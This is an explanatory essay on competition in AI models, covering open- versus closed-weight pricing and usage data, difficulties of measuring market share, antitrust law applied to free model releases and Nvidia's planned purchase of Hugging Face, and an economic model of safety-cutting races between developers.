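Nagle and Yue studied how buyers choose between open and closed models, using daily prices and usage from OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and each model's scores on standard tests. When several hosts sold the same model, Nagle and Yue used the lowest price. The average price over the summer, weighted by usage, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but handled only 21% of tokens and earned 4% of revenue.

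Nagle and Yue then estimated how much buyers could have saved. For each week of the summer, they looked for closed models that had an open rival with both a higher score and a lower price. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost about ten times as much as Alibaba's Qwen 235B and scored lower in science and coding, but got far more use. They calculated that total spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70% if all users of such closed models had switched to the better open ones. Extending this result to their estimate of the whole market gave savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

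That figure is uncertain because OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market, and its customers may not be typical. The calculation also depends on test scores fully measuring quality and on closed developers keeping their prices the same while their customers left.

Nagle and Yue also calculated what users of open models would pay if those models did not exist. This figure was much smaller, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, partly because many open models had cheap closed alternatives. But this calculation also holds closed models' prices fixed. If cheap open models keep those prices down, users of closed models would also pay more if open models disappeared, so the current benefit of open weights could be well above $1.23 billion.

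Open-weight models' share of usage has grown a lot since 2025. On Vercel's gateway, they handled 11% of tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and 36% in July. Their share reached a record 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) gives 69% for one week on OpenRouter, counting only tokens that the site attributes to a named model.

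One likely reason is that companies have been spending more on AI than they planned. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months, and that companies are rethinking where they use the most expensive models because they fear runaway costs.

Spending has shifted to open-weight models more slowly than usage has. They received less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway from April to June and 8.6% in July. Nearly all of July's increase went to two new models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Buyers will evidently pay more for an open model if it can do harder work.

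### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Amazon tested several models, including Ergo, on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65.4% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.41 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon claims that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus, which implies that Opus cost about $14 per task.

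The Rundown AI notes that retries and human review could reduce this saving. Retries alone make little difference, since the cost per completed task (cost per task divided by success rate) is about $2.20 for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus. Dealing with failures matters more. On 100 tasks, Ergo saves about $1,270 but fails about 20 more times, so Opus is cheaper overall if each failure takes more than about $64 of an engineer's time to find and fix. An hour or so of work could easily cost that much, so a careful buyer might sensibly choose Opus even though it costs ten times as much to run.

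A buyer who looked only at public tests could miss this difference. Ergo beat Opus 74.2 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but lost 20.5 to 60.1 on Amazon's private set of very long tasks. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public tests miss many of the most impressive improvements in leading closed models. If so, some of the closed models that Nagle and Yue counted as inferior were better at the work buyers needed.

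A better model can be worth a higher price. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien, a software developer, ran Ergo and Opus once each to turn a podcast transcript into a summary with links. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Opus found 32 working links to Ergo's 20, and it requested confirmation before including a personal topic. Bien thought Opus was worth three to five times the price for this job.

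Nagle and Yue offer other explanations, though they can't separate these with their data. Some buyers want an established company to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Others would have to rewrite instructions they had tuned to one model. Some don't know that a cheaper model has caught up. Some believe that a Chinese model will send their data to China even if they run it on their own machines, which Nagle and Yue regard as a misunderstanding.

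Vercel's data suggest that quality explains much of customers' choice of model, at least for difficult work. Vercel's customers can change models easily, and many do, but in July Anthropic still received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. These buyers seem to use cheap models for routine jobs and expensive ones for jobs where mistakes would do more harm. For the harder jobs, a closed model is worth much more to them than an open one, so the open model does little to limit the closed model's price.

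### Why market shares are hard to measure

A competition authority usually defines a market, calculates each company's share, and asks whether any company has enough power to raise prices. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic as possible measures of share. Thomas argues that comparable data for the whole market is hard to find because people use models in so many different ways.

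Turnover does not reflect most of the use of a free model. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, nobody records a sale. If it pays a host to run the model instead, the host records the turnover and the developer may receive nothing.

Token counts include only text that passes through services that report their figures, so they also leave out the hospital. They give more weight to models that use more tokens per request, such as Kimi K3, which used about twelve times as many as its predecessor on Vercel's gateway. Definitions also vary. Vercel's open-weight share covers only four Chinese developers serving their own models, so it excludes models such as Ergo.

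Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers counts as one download, while a test program that fetches the file every night counts as 365 a year. Web traffic shows how many people visit a chatbot's site but excludes the use of models built into other companies' software. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines downloads, the number of adapted versions, share of hosted use and performance. Together, these measures show more fully which open models people are adopting, but they don't add up to a single market share.

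Thomas concludes that, without reliable shares, an authority has to combine the usual steps into a single analysis of how competition works, and that this will need more research, especially surveys. An authority could, for example, ask buyers what they would do if a closed model's price rose by 10%. It could also study what happens when a new model appears, as Demirer and colleagues did with Anthropic's Sonnet models in 2025. They found each new version mainly took usage from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. An open-weight model could therefore have had a large share of tokens without putting much pressure on Sonnet's price. That may no longer be true, because Vercel says GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 now do a meaningful share of work that once went to closed models. In a market that changes this quickly, an authority would have to repeat its surveys often.

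### Chips, cloud computing and the cost of research

One objection to this case for open weights, raised by NTIA, is that they do little to loosen control of chips and cloud computing. Competition between hosts can bring the price of a model down to the cost of running it, but that cost includes the profits of the chip maker and the cloud company. Suppose that 80 cents of the $2 in the contract example is profit for a chip maker with no close rival. Even if a hundred hosts competed, each would still have to pay the 80 cents and pass it on to the law firm.

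Cheaper models may even increase those profits. In July 2026 the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell, but customers used 59% more tokens and spent 37% more. Companies that own the infrastructure also have an advantage in hosting models. The Rundown AI notes that the top speeds Amazon advertises for Ergo depend on Amazon's own cloud setup, so other hosts may not match them.

The objection is right about where competition stops, but removing one company's profit from the price still helps the buyer, even if another company's profit remains. Open weights can also help new chip makers a little. Cerebras, which designs its own chips, can offer any open model its hardware can run, but it would need the developer's permission to offer a closed one.

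The other main objection is that free models may discourage companies from paying for expensive research. In the contract example, better open models cut the closed developer's margin from $4 to $0.50 per contract. If its model had cost $1 billion to train, the developer would have to process 2 billion contracts to recover the money, instead of 250 million. A developer that expected this might not train the model. Buyers would then miss out on a better product a few years later, and the loss would not appear in price data.

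The objection is stronger if open developers copy closed ones, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are true, open models largely depend on research that closed developers paid for. But Interconnects says distillation has become harder. Much of a coding model's ability now comes from the practice environments and instructions its developer used in training, and these are easier to hide than the model's answers.

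So far there is little sign that open weights have removed the reward for being ahead. Anthropic has received more than 60% of spending in every month that Vercel has measured, including those when open models tripled their share of tokens. Another essay from Interconnects predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years, and that open models will generate more value overall, spread across many more companies. If that is roughly right, closed developers will still have a strong reason to invest.

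It is less clear who will keep paying for open models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness to developers cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be expecting larger benefits later. Amazon, for example, can earn money from Ergo by renting out the machines that run it. A company with no such business has to find another way to recover its costs, and if it can't, it may stop publishing its best models.

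## When openness itself shuts out rivals

A company that gives a model away has to earn its money somewhere else, and some ways of earning it also keep rivals out of the market. Legislators wrote antitrust law to deal with this kind of harmful competition. Such competition hurts buyers, even when it hurts no one else, by letting a company gain or keep the power to charge them more or offer them less.

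Openness can help a company shut out rivals in four ways. A developer can publish its early models and, once users depend on them, restrict the later ones. It can publish weights under a licence that excludes its competitors. It can use a free model to increase demand for something else it sells, such as chips or cloud computing. And a company can control the site or software through which everybody's models reach their users. The same company may do several of these things, but they harm rivals in different ways, and courts treat them differently.

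### Opening first and closing later

Khan warned founders about developers that switch from open to closed. The best-documented case is Google's Android operating system for phones. Google published Android's code, and any phone maker could use and change it for free. By 2018 Android ran on about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices, according to the European Commission. But Google kept its app store out of the open code, and a phone without the store was hard to sell in Europe. A manufacturer that wanted the store had to install Google's search app and browser and promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.

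The Commission found that this promise had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version of Android, Fire OS. It fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. An EU court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Android's code stayed open and its licence allowed Amazon to make its version, but Google could still exclude Amazon because phone makers also needed a closed Google product.

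Meta is the nearest equivalent among model developers. It began publishing its Llama models in 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the policy in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By September 2026, Forlini was listing Meta among the "closed-source AI heavyweights" in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*.

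Companies that had built products on Llama were in a better position than a phone maker that lost the app store. They still had their copies, and they could switch to a newer model from Alibaba or Moonshot. But a saved copy loses value as other models improve, and its users cannot easily improve it themselves. When Redis, the company behind a widely used database, restricted its licence in March 2024, Amazon, Google and others backed a free continuation of the old code within about a week. Redis returned to an open-source licence in 2025. Few of Llama's users could have continued its development in the same way, because training the next version of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

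US law would give those users little help. Even a monopolist may normally choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of a resort's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Supreme Court later described that case as close to the outer limit of liability. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the developer had monopoly power, so no one can bring a strong case of this kind until an open-weight developer becomes dominant. Meta, for example, was losing its share of downloads to Chinese developers well before it closed its models.

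### Licences that keep out competitors

A developer can publish a model's weights and still choose who benefits. Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 allowed commercial use, but any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Very few companies were that large, and most of them, including Google, Apple and ByteDance, competed with Meta for users or advertising.

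Meta counted a company's users as of the model's release date. A start-up that later passed 700 million users could therefore keep using Llama 2, but it would need Meta's permission to use the next version. In practice, the clause let Meta veto the use of its models by its largest rivals and by any new company that grew big enough.

Another clause, which affected much smaller companies, forbade them from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A start-up could build a customer service tool on Llama, but it could not use Llama's answers to train its own model. Closed developers impose similar terms. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required anyone who trained a model on Llama's output to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. This requirement hinders rivals much less, although it advertises Meta's product.

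Amazon requires larger companies to get a separate agreement before they sell access to Ergo. This limits competition in hosting, the source of most of the savings from open weights, but not who can use the model or train a rival to it. Such a clause could cost buyers more than Meta's 700 million limit did, even though it sounds less restrictive, because a few large hosts can put a lot of downward pressure on prices.

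None of these terms is likely to break the law if the developer lacks market power. The developer could have kept the weights to itself, so a restricted release usually leaves rivals no worse off than no release. Rivals can be worse off if the free model has already driven unrestricted alternatives out of the market, but plenty of unrestricted models are available in late 2026.

### Giving the model away to sell the chips

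Joel Spolsky, a software developer, described the logic of this practice in a 2002 essay, *Strategy Letter V*. Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Spolsky concluded that smart companies try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible.

Suppose an insurer will pay up to $10 to have AI process a claim, which takes a model and the computing power to run it. If the only good model costs $6 per claim, the suppliers of computing power can charge at most $4 between them. If an equally good free model arrives, they can charge up to $10. The insurer keeps most of the $6 saved on the model if many suppliers compete, but if only one company supplies the chips, that company may take most of it by raising its price.

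Zuckerberg was open about this reasoning in the 2024 letter, writing that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by giving models away, and doing so protected it from depending on a competitor's model. Nvidia has a more direct interest. As Forlini explains, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are big customers that now design their own chips, so Nvidia sees open-weight models as a major source of future revenue. Hospitals and banks that run open models need chips and are unlikely to design their own. Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, more than any other contributor.

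This gives open models a source of funding and is not harmful in itself. It becomes harmful if the free product stops working well with competitors' chips, or if it drives out the independent developers on whom those competitors rely. Critics have raised a similar concern about Nvidia's software. In 2024 the campaign group Demand Progress and nine others asked the Justice Department to investigate how Nvidia bundles software with its chips. They said the practice "acts to lock in customers and stifles innovation", according to ThePrint.

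### Why a free file rarely counts as predatory pricing

A developer that sells its models might complain that nobody can compete with a price of zero. In the US, it would have to overcome the precedent set by *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about cheap cigarettes. Liggett sold unbranded cigarettes. When Brown & Williamson, which earned most of its profit from famous brands, began selling unbranded ones too, Liggett accused it of selling them at a loss to push up the price of cheap cigarettes and protect the expensive ones. Liggett lost, even though the Court accepted that a jury could reasonably find both the intention and about 18 months of prices below cost.

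Liggett lost because it couldn't show that Brown & Williamson was likely to recover its losses. A plaintiff has to prove that the seller's price was below an appropriate measure of its costs, and that the seller had a realistic chance of recovering the loss later by charging more than a competitive price. For a monopolisation claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the Court required a "dangerous probability" of recovery. If the seller never recovers the loss, buyers have had cheap goods, and the Court called failed predation "in general a boon to consumers".

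To apply the first part to a model, suppose a developer spends $500 million on training and $5 million on preparing the release. A million people download the weights, and the hosting site pays for the transfers. The result depends on what the court counts as a cost.

| Measure of cost | What it includes | Cost per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average variable cost | Costs that rise with each extra copy | About $0 |
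| Average avoidable cost | Costs the developer would save by not publishing the finished model | $5 |
| Average total cost | Everything, including training | $505 |

The Supreme Court has never chosen a measure of cost, but lower courts mostly use variable cost or something close to it. By that standard, a price of zero is not below cost. Under total cost, the release would look predatory, but so would every free web browser and most free software. Avoidable cost depends on whether the court examines the decision to train the model or the decision to publish it. The developer could save the whole $505 million by not training the model, but only $5 million by not publishing it once it exists. A plaintiff would therefore argue that the developer trained the model in order to give it away, while the developer would argue that it only published a model it already had.

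The second part of the test is even harder for the plaintiff to meet. If the free model drives out every rival, the developer still can't charge more for the published weights, because any host can offer them at about the cost of running them. It can charge for a new closed model, but competition from the old weights will limit that price. Another company can also adapt the old weights to enter the market, an option that Brown & Williamson's cigarette price cuts didn't give its competitors.

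The developer might recover its money from another product instead. Liggett's theory worked this way, since the later profits were to come partly from branded cigarettes. But a cloud company that publishes a model earns more from renting out machines whether or not any other developer goes out of business. Because the release makes commercial sense without driving out rivals, a court would have trouble calling it predatory.

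The closest precedent for a free digital product is *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), in which a federal appeals court considered Microsoft's free browser, Internet Explorer. The judges saw nothing unlawful in offering it "free of charge or even at a negative price", but they ruled against Microsoft for the contracts and technical measures it used to keep a rival browser off people's computers. In the Android decision, the company also got into trouble for the conditions it attached to a free product.

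EU law is easier on the plaintiff in one respect. Authorities presume that a dominant company is abusing its position if it charges less than average variable cost, and they don't have to prove that it could recover the loss. They would still have to show that the developer was dominant, and a variable cost of about zero would also make below-cost pricing hard to prove.

A complaint about a hosted service would have better prospects. Every answer uses electricity and time on expensive chips, so a developer that charges $1 for a task that costs $2 to run is selling below variable cost. But if the model is open, other hosts can return as soon as the price rises, which again makes the loss hard to recover.

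### What a state subsidy would change

Suppose a government pays $400 million of the $500 million training bill. The price of the weights and the cost of another copy are both still zero, so the first part of the *Brooke Group* test gives the same result. But the subsidy lets the developer keep publishing free models after an unsubsidised rival would have run out of money.

This helps the developer in court, because it is hard to accuse a company of planning to recover its losses when it doesn't need to. But the Court's reassurance about consumers assumed that the seller wants a profit. A government may want its country's models to become the world standard, or want foreign companies to depend on them, and either aim could harm buyers without raising prices. A test based on later price rises would miss that harm.

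A government subsidy does not by itself show that an open model shuts out rivals. The Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers received public money, and it published everything another developer would need to copy its work. A competition authority would have to look at what the government gets in return for the subsidy and whether rivals can use what the government paid for.

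The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since 2023, is better suited to this problem than predatory pricing law. It lets the Commission investigate subsidies from outside the EU that distort competition inside it. The Commission can weigh the distortion against the subsidy's benefits and doesn't have to prove recoupment. But the regulation applies only to companies that do business in the EU, and it is unclear whether a developer that merely lets Europeans download a file is doing business there.

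### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

A developer can give away its weights and still depend on another company to distribute them. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models, and over 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it. It works with chips and cloud services from many suppliers. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) gives that neutrality as a big reason for its popularity.

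Nvidia had wanted a larger part of Hugging Face for some time. It joined a 2023 investment round that valued the company at $4.5 billion. In 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites, Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia because its founders wanted to stay independent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, would not confirm the offer. On September 2, 2026, the two companies signed an agreement worth $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. Roughly $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion will go to employees who stay.

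Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made several promises about the company's deal to buy Hugging Face. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face*, a page on Inside the Suits, a site that tracks executives' public commitments, finds three of them in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, people will be able to upload and download the models they choose, and other chip makers' products will still work with it. The fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips to build or run models through Hugging Face, is in a post on Nvidia's website but not in the filing.

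Because the promises appear in the filing, investors could sue if Nvidia had misled them, but a rival chip maker has no obvious right to enforce the promises. An authority would have to make them a legally binding condition of the merger to give rivals that right.

#### Why the deal might help open models

Nvidia argues that Hugging Face needs money and computing power to grow, and that Nvidia has plenty of both. Delangue says that Hugging Face approached Huang for this reason and hopes to reach 100 million users. An S&P Global analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) agreed that Hugging Face probably needs "deeper pockets". Nvidia also says that neutrality is in its own interest. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters the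 site can attract more developers only if they trust it and can run their models anywhere.

Some Europeans also see an opportunity. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, argues that governments could adapt open models, host them locally and rely less on large technology companies that keep data outside the EU. That is a good argument for open models, but Europeans can already download them, so the purchase would help only if Nvidia's money made the models better or easier to use.

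#### Why it might harm them

The critics expect Nvidia to make models built for other chips slightly less convenient to use, rather than ban them. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, points to Transformers, a software library that Hugging Face maintains. Developers use it to load and run models, so a new model usually needs to work with it to find an audience. Hartford told Forlini that Hugging Face already leans towards Nvidia because most people use Nvidia's chips. After the deal, Hugging Face's staff would also have a reason to favour Nvidia over its competitors.

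They could do so without breaking any of the four promises. New models might work with Nvidia's chips on the day of release and with AMD's six weeks later. The button for running a model might run it on Nvidia's machines unless the user changes a setting. Hugging Face could also see which models are becoming popular, and on which chips, before Nvidia's competitors knew.

The sums make the worry reasonable. Nvidia's revenue is more than $200 billion a year, so a bias that raised its sales by just 0.1% would bring in more than Hugging Face's entire current revenue of $150 million. Boitano is right that an obvious bias would drive developers away and waste most of the purchase price, but a small bias might not, and it would be more profitable than no bias.

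Developers have some protection. Transformers is open-source, so another company could maintain its own version, and anyone can copy the weights to another site. Moving 18 million users would be harder, because they have established habits and their projects link to one another. Google's control of Android also depended less on the code than on the apps and services around it.

#### What the authorities are asking

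On October 28, 2026, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was looking into Nvidia's Hugging Face deal. Officials want to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. They are also asking whether Nvidia could use the site to gain leverage over rivals and how the deal would affect Hugging Face's competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not the specific questions.

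The department's wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under the Biden administration, covers its acquisitions, its stakes in other companies, and whether it pressured customers. Officials are also reportedly examining whether Nvidia arranged a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review, since it licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders instead of buying the company. Stan also reports that Nvidia is in talks to buy Reflection AI, which develops open models, or to invest more in it. An authority that looked at each deal separately might approve all of them and miss that together they would give one company chips, models and the main place to find models.

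Nvidia gave up a $40 billion purchase of Arm in 2022 after American and European regulators objected. Arm licensed its processor designs to the whole industry, including Nvidia's competitors, and Hugging Face is in a similar position. But a chip maker couldn't legally use Arm's designs without a licence, whereas a developer can get most open weights elsewhere. This makes the case against the Hugging Face deal somewhat weaker than the case against the Arm deal.

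In the US, whether companies must report a merger depends mainly on its price, and this one is easily large enough. In the EU, Hugging Face's sales are too small for the usual €250 million threshold. An alternative rule lowers the threshold to €100 million but adds conditions on sales in at least three member states. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about €130 million, so it would need to earn more than three-quarters of that in the EU to meet even the lower threshold.

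A less direct route runs through national authorities, some of which can call in a deal that falls below their own thresholds and refer it to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU's merger law. According to EU Reporter, Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a software company with negligible revenue, and the Commission approved the deal. Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review it. By the spring of 2026, while the court was considering the case, the Commission had accepted no further referrals of this type, according to *Catch me if you can part II*, a note by the law firm Weil. The ruling due in December will therefore affect whether the Commission can review the Hugging Face deal. If it can't, a national authority could still challenge the purchase as an abuse of dominance, which the EU's top court allowed in *Towercast* (2023), but it would first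 have to prove that Nvidia is dominant.

The Commission may therefore lack the power to conduct the full investigation that, as Bologa reported, the ten civil society organisations want. Their fear that Europe would come to depend on one company's chips also goes beyond whether the website stays neutral. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* expects Nvidia's neutrality pledge to be the central issue on both sides of the Atlantic. But Nvidia could keep that pledge in full and still increase Europe's dependence on its chips by making open models more popular.

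#### The deal in December 2026

The promises remained in place while Huang, who had made them, was out of his job for a few weeks in November. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on November 11. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Delangue had restated Hugging Face's commitment to open source amid uncertainty about Nvidia's plans. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and he resumed the job on December 1. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, argued that the episode showed how weak antitrust enforcement had left the economy dependent on a single company, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Digital rights group blames weak antitrust enforcement for Nvidia CEO saga* (2026).

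Delangue says the change of leadership did not stop the purchase. EconoTimes reported that, as of December 4, the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it. The episode gives regulators a good reason not to rely on an executive's word. Hugging Face will be choosing its default settings for many years, and Nvidia's next chief executive may care less about open models than Huang does.

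### Is it too early to intervene?

*Open (For Business)* (2023), by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that open AI does little by itself to spread power. Developers need computing power, data, human labour and software frameworks for building models. A few companies control most of these, and publishing weights doesn't change that. Two of the main frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. When outsiders build with a company's framework, the company can easily adopt their improvements because their work already fits its systems. Widder, West and Whittaker accept that openness makes models easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but they object to treating it as a substitute for antitrust enforcement.

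Events since then have supported the critique on chips and cloud computing. Moonshot published one of the best models in July 2026 and still had to turn customers away because it did not have enough machines. The critique looks less convincing for the models themselves. Several of the strongest open-weight developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, are newcomers, and they have taken users from Meta and Google. Open weights seem to have spread power among model developers while leaving chips and cloud computing concentrated.

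Legal scholars who distrust predictions of monopoly argue for waiting. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares regulators to the police in the film, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Barnett notes that leading technology companies often lose their position quickly. Cisco was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, and Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable until the iPhone. Barnett focuses on partnerships like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which a large company supplies money and computing power and a smaller one supplies expertise. Developers usually have several such partners, so no single partner can easily cut them off. Barnett thinks these partnerships have mostly helped new companies enter the market.

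Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) supports this. It argues that if a court wrongly allows a harmful practice, high prices will attract competitors who undo some of the damage, but if the court wrongly bans a useful practice, the ban applies to everyone and may last for decades. An authority that banned free models as predatory would make the second mistake, and buyers would lose the money those models save them.

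One objection to Barnett's examples is that they include only leaders that fell. In 2024 a US court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, a market it had led for some twenty years. Nvidia has led in AI chips since before ChatGPT appeared, even though the most popular models have changed several times. There is a good case for not intervening where the leader changes every few months, as it does among open-weight models, but the case is much weaker for chips.

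The harm from a delay also depends on what the company has done. If a licence turns out to exclude rivals, a court can order the developer to change it, and users who have kept older weights lose little in the meantime. But if Nvidia owned Hugging Face for five years and combined its engineers, storage and software with its own, an authority would find it very hard to separate the two companies.

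## When competition speeds up dangerous capabilities

A company that shuts out its rivals hurts buyers. But competition can also do harm, even when buyers benefit, if companies win customers by taking risks with other people's safety. Prices fall and new firms enter, but people outside the transaction are harmed, like a family living above a late-night takeaway. In AI, the fear is that developers trying to keep up with one another will build dangerous capabilities sooner and test them less.

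The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey helmets to illustrate a simple version of the problem in a 1973 essay. Most professional players didn't wear a helmet, though many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Going without gave a player a small advantage over players who wore one, but when everyone went without, nobody had the advantage and everyone was more likely to get hurt.

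Maurice Stucke, a law professor and former Justice Department antitrust lawyer, took up this idea in *Is Competition Always Good?* (2013), arguing that competition can leave society worse off when what is good for each competitor is bad for all of them together. *Competition Overdose* (2020), which he wrote with Ariel Ezrachi, a competition law professor at Oxford, gives examples such as the European scandal in which ready meals labelled as beef contained horse. Supermarkets had pressed their suppliers for ever cheaper meat, and some suppliers cheated.

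Vehicle emissions testing is a closer parallel to AI than the horse meat case, because the harm fell on people other than the customers. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. State rules limited what garages could charge for a test, so leniency was one of the few ways to compete. AI developers can also compete on price and quality, which should weaken the effect, but the study shows that competition can lead firms to please customers in ways that harm others, even in an ordinary market with many firms.

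### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this kind of pressure could affect AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins, so a careful team can lose to a less able one. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60% chance of building a useful AI and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

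Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

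Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader has 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.1. The runner-up could beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, for an expected value of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or only 0.4, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, its score would be 0.3, and the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to win. The runner-up would then get about 0.3 whether it won or lost, so it would have no reason to overtake. The leader therefore can't go above 0.6 without being overtaken, and the chance of a disaster is 40%.

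The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. If the runner-up's capability rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the lead would shrink to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster would double to 80%.

The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The formulas give these average chances of a disaster when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

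| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk of disaster because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins. When no team knows any team's capability, each of five teams has a one in five chance of winning, so cutting safety by one percentage point lowers a team's expected value by only a fifth of a point. The cut also raises the team's chance of winning by one point, and winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times enmity. The gain and the loss are equal when safety is 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. With two teams, the loss from the same cut is half a point, which is enough to keep both at complete safety.

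Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because no team can tell that it is behind and needs to take risks to win. In the table, teams that know only their own capability run more risk than teams that know everyone's, but this reverses when capability matters much more than risk-taking. With two teams and a µ of 5, the risk is 3% if each team knows only its own capability and 10% if all capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks when they can't see their rivals' capabilities, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

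These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's enmity. Some of the model's assumptions also make races look more dangerous than they are. The model has a single finish line, but real developers release a new model every few months and can make good money in second place. A team that expects another chance next quarter has less reason to take risks now. The model also leaves out courts, regulators and customers, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some do, but preventing a coding assistant from deleting users' files by mistake makes it both safer and easier to sell.

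Other assumptions make races look safer than they are. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a runner-up's product can do harm too. A disaster in the model also harms every team as much as it harms anyone else. A real developer might bear only a small part of the damage, most of which could fall on others, and it would then have more reason to skimp on safety than the model's teams do.

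### Why developers don't slow down alone

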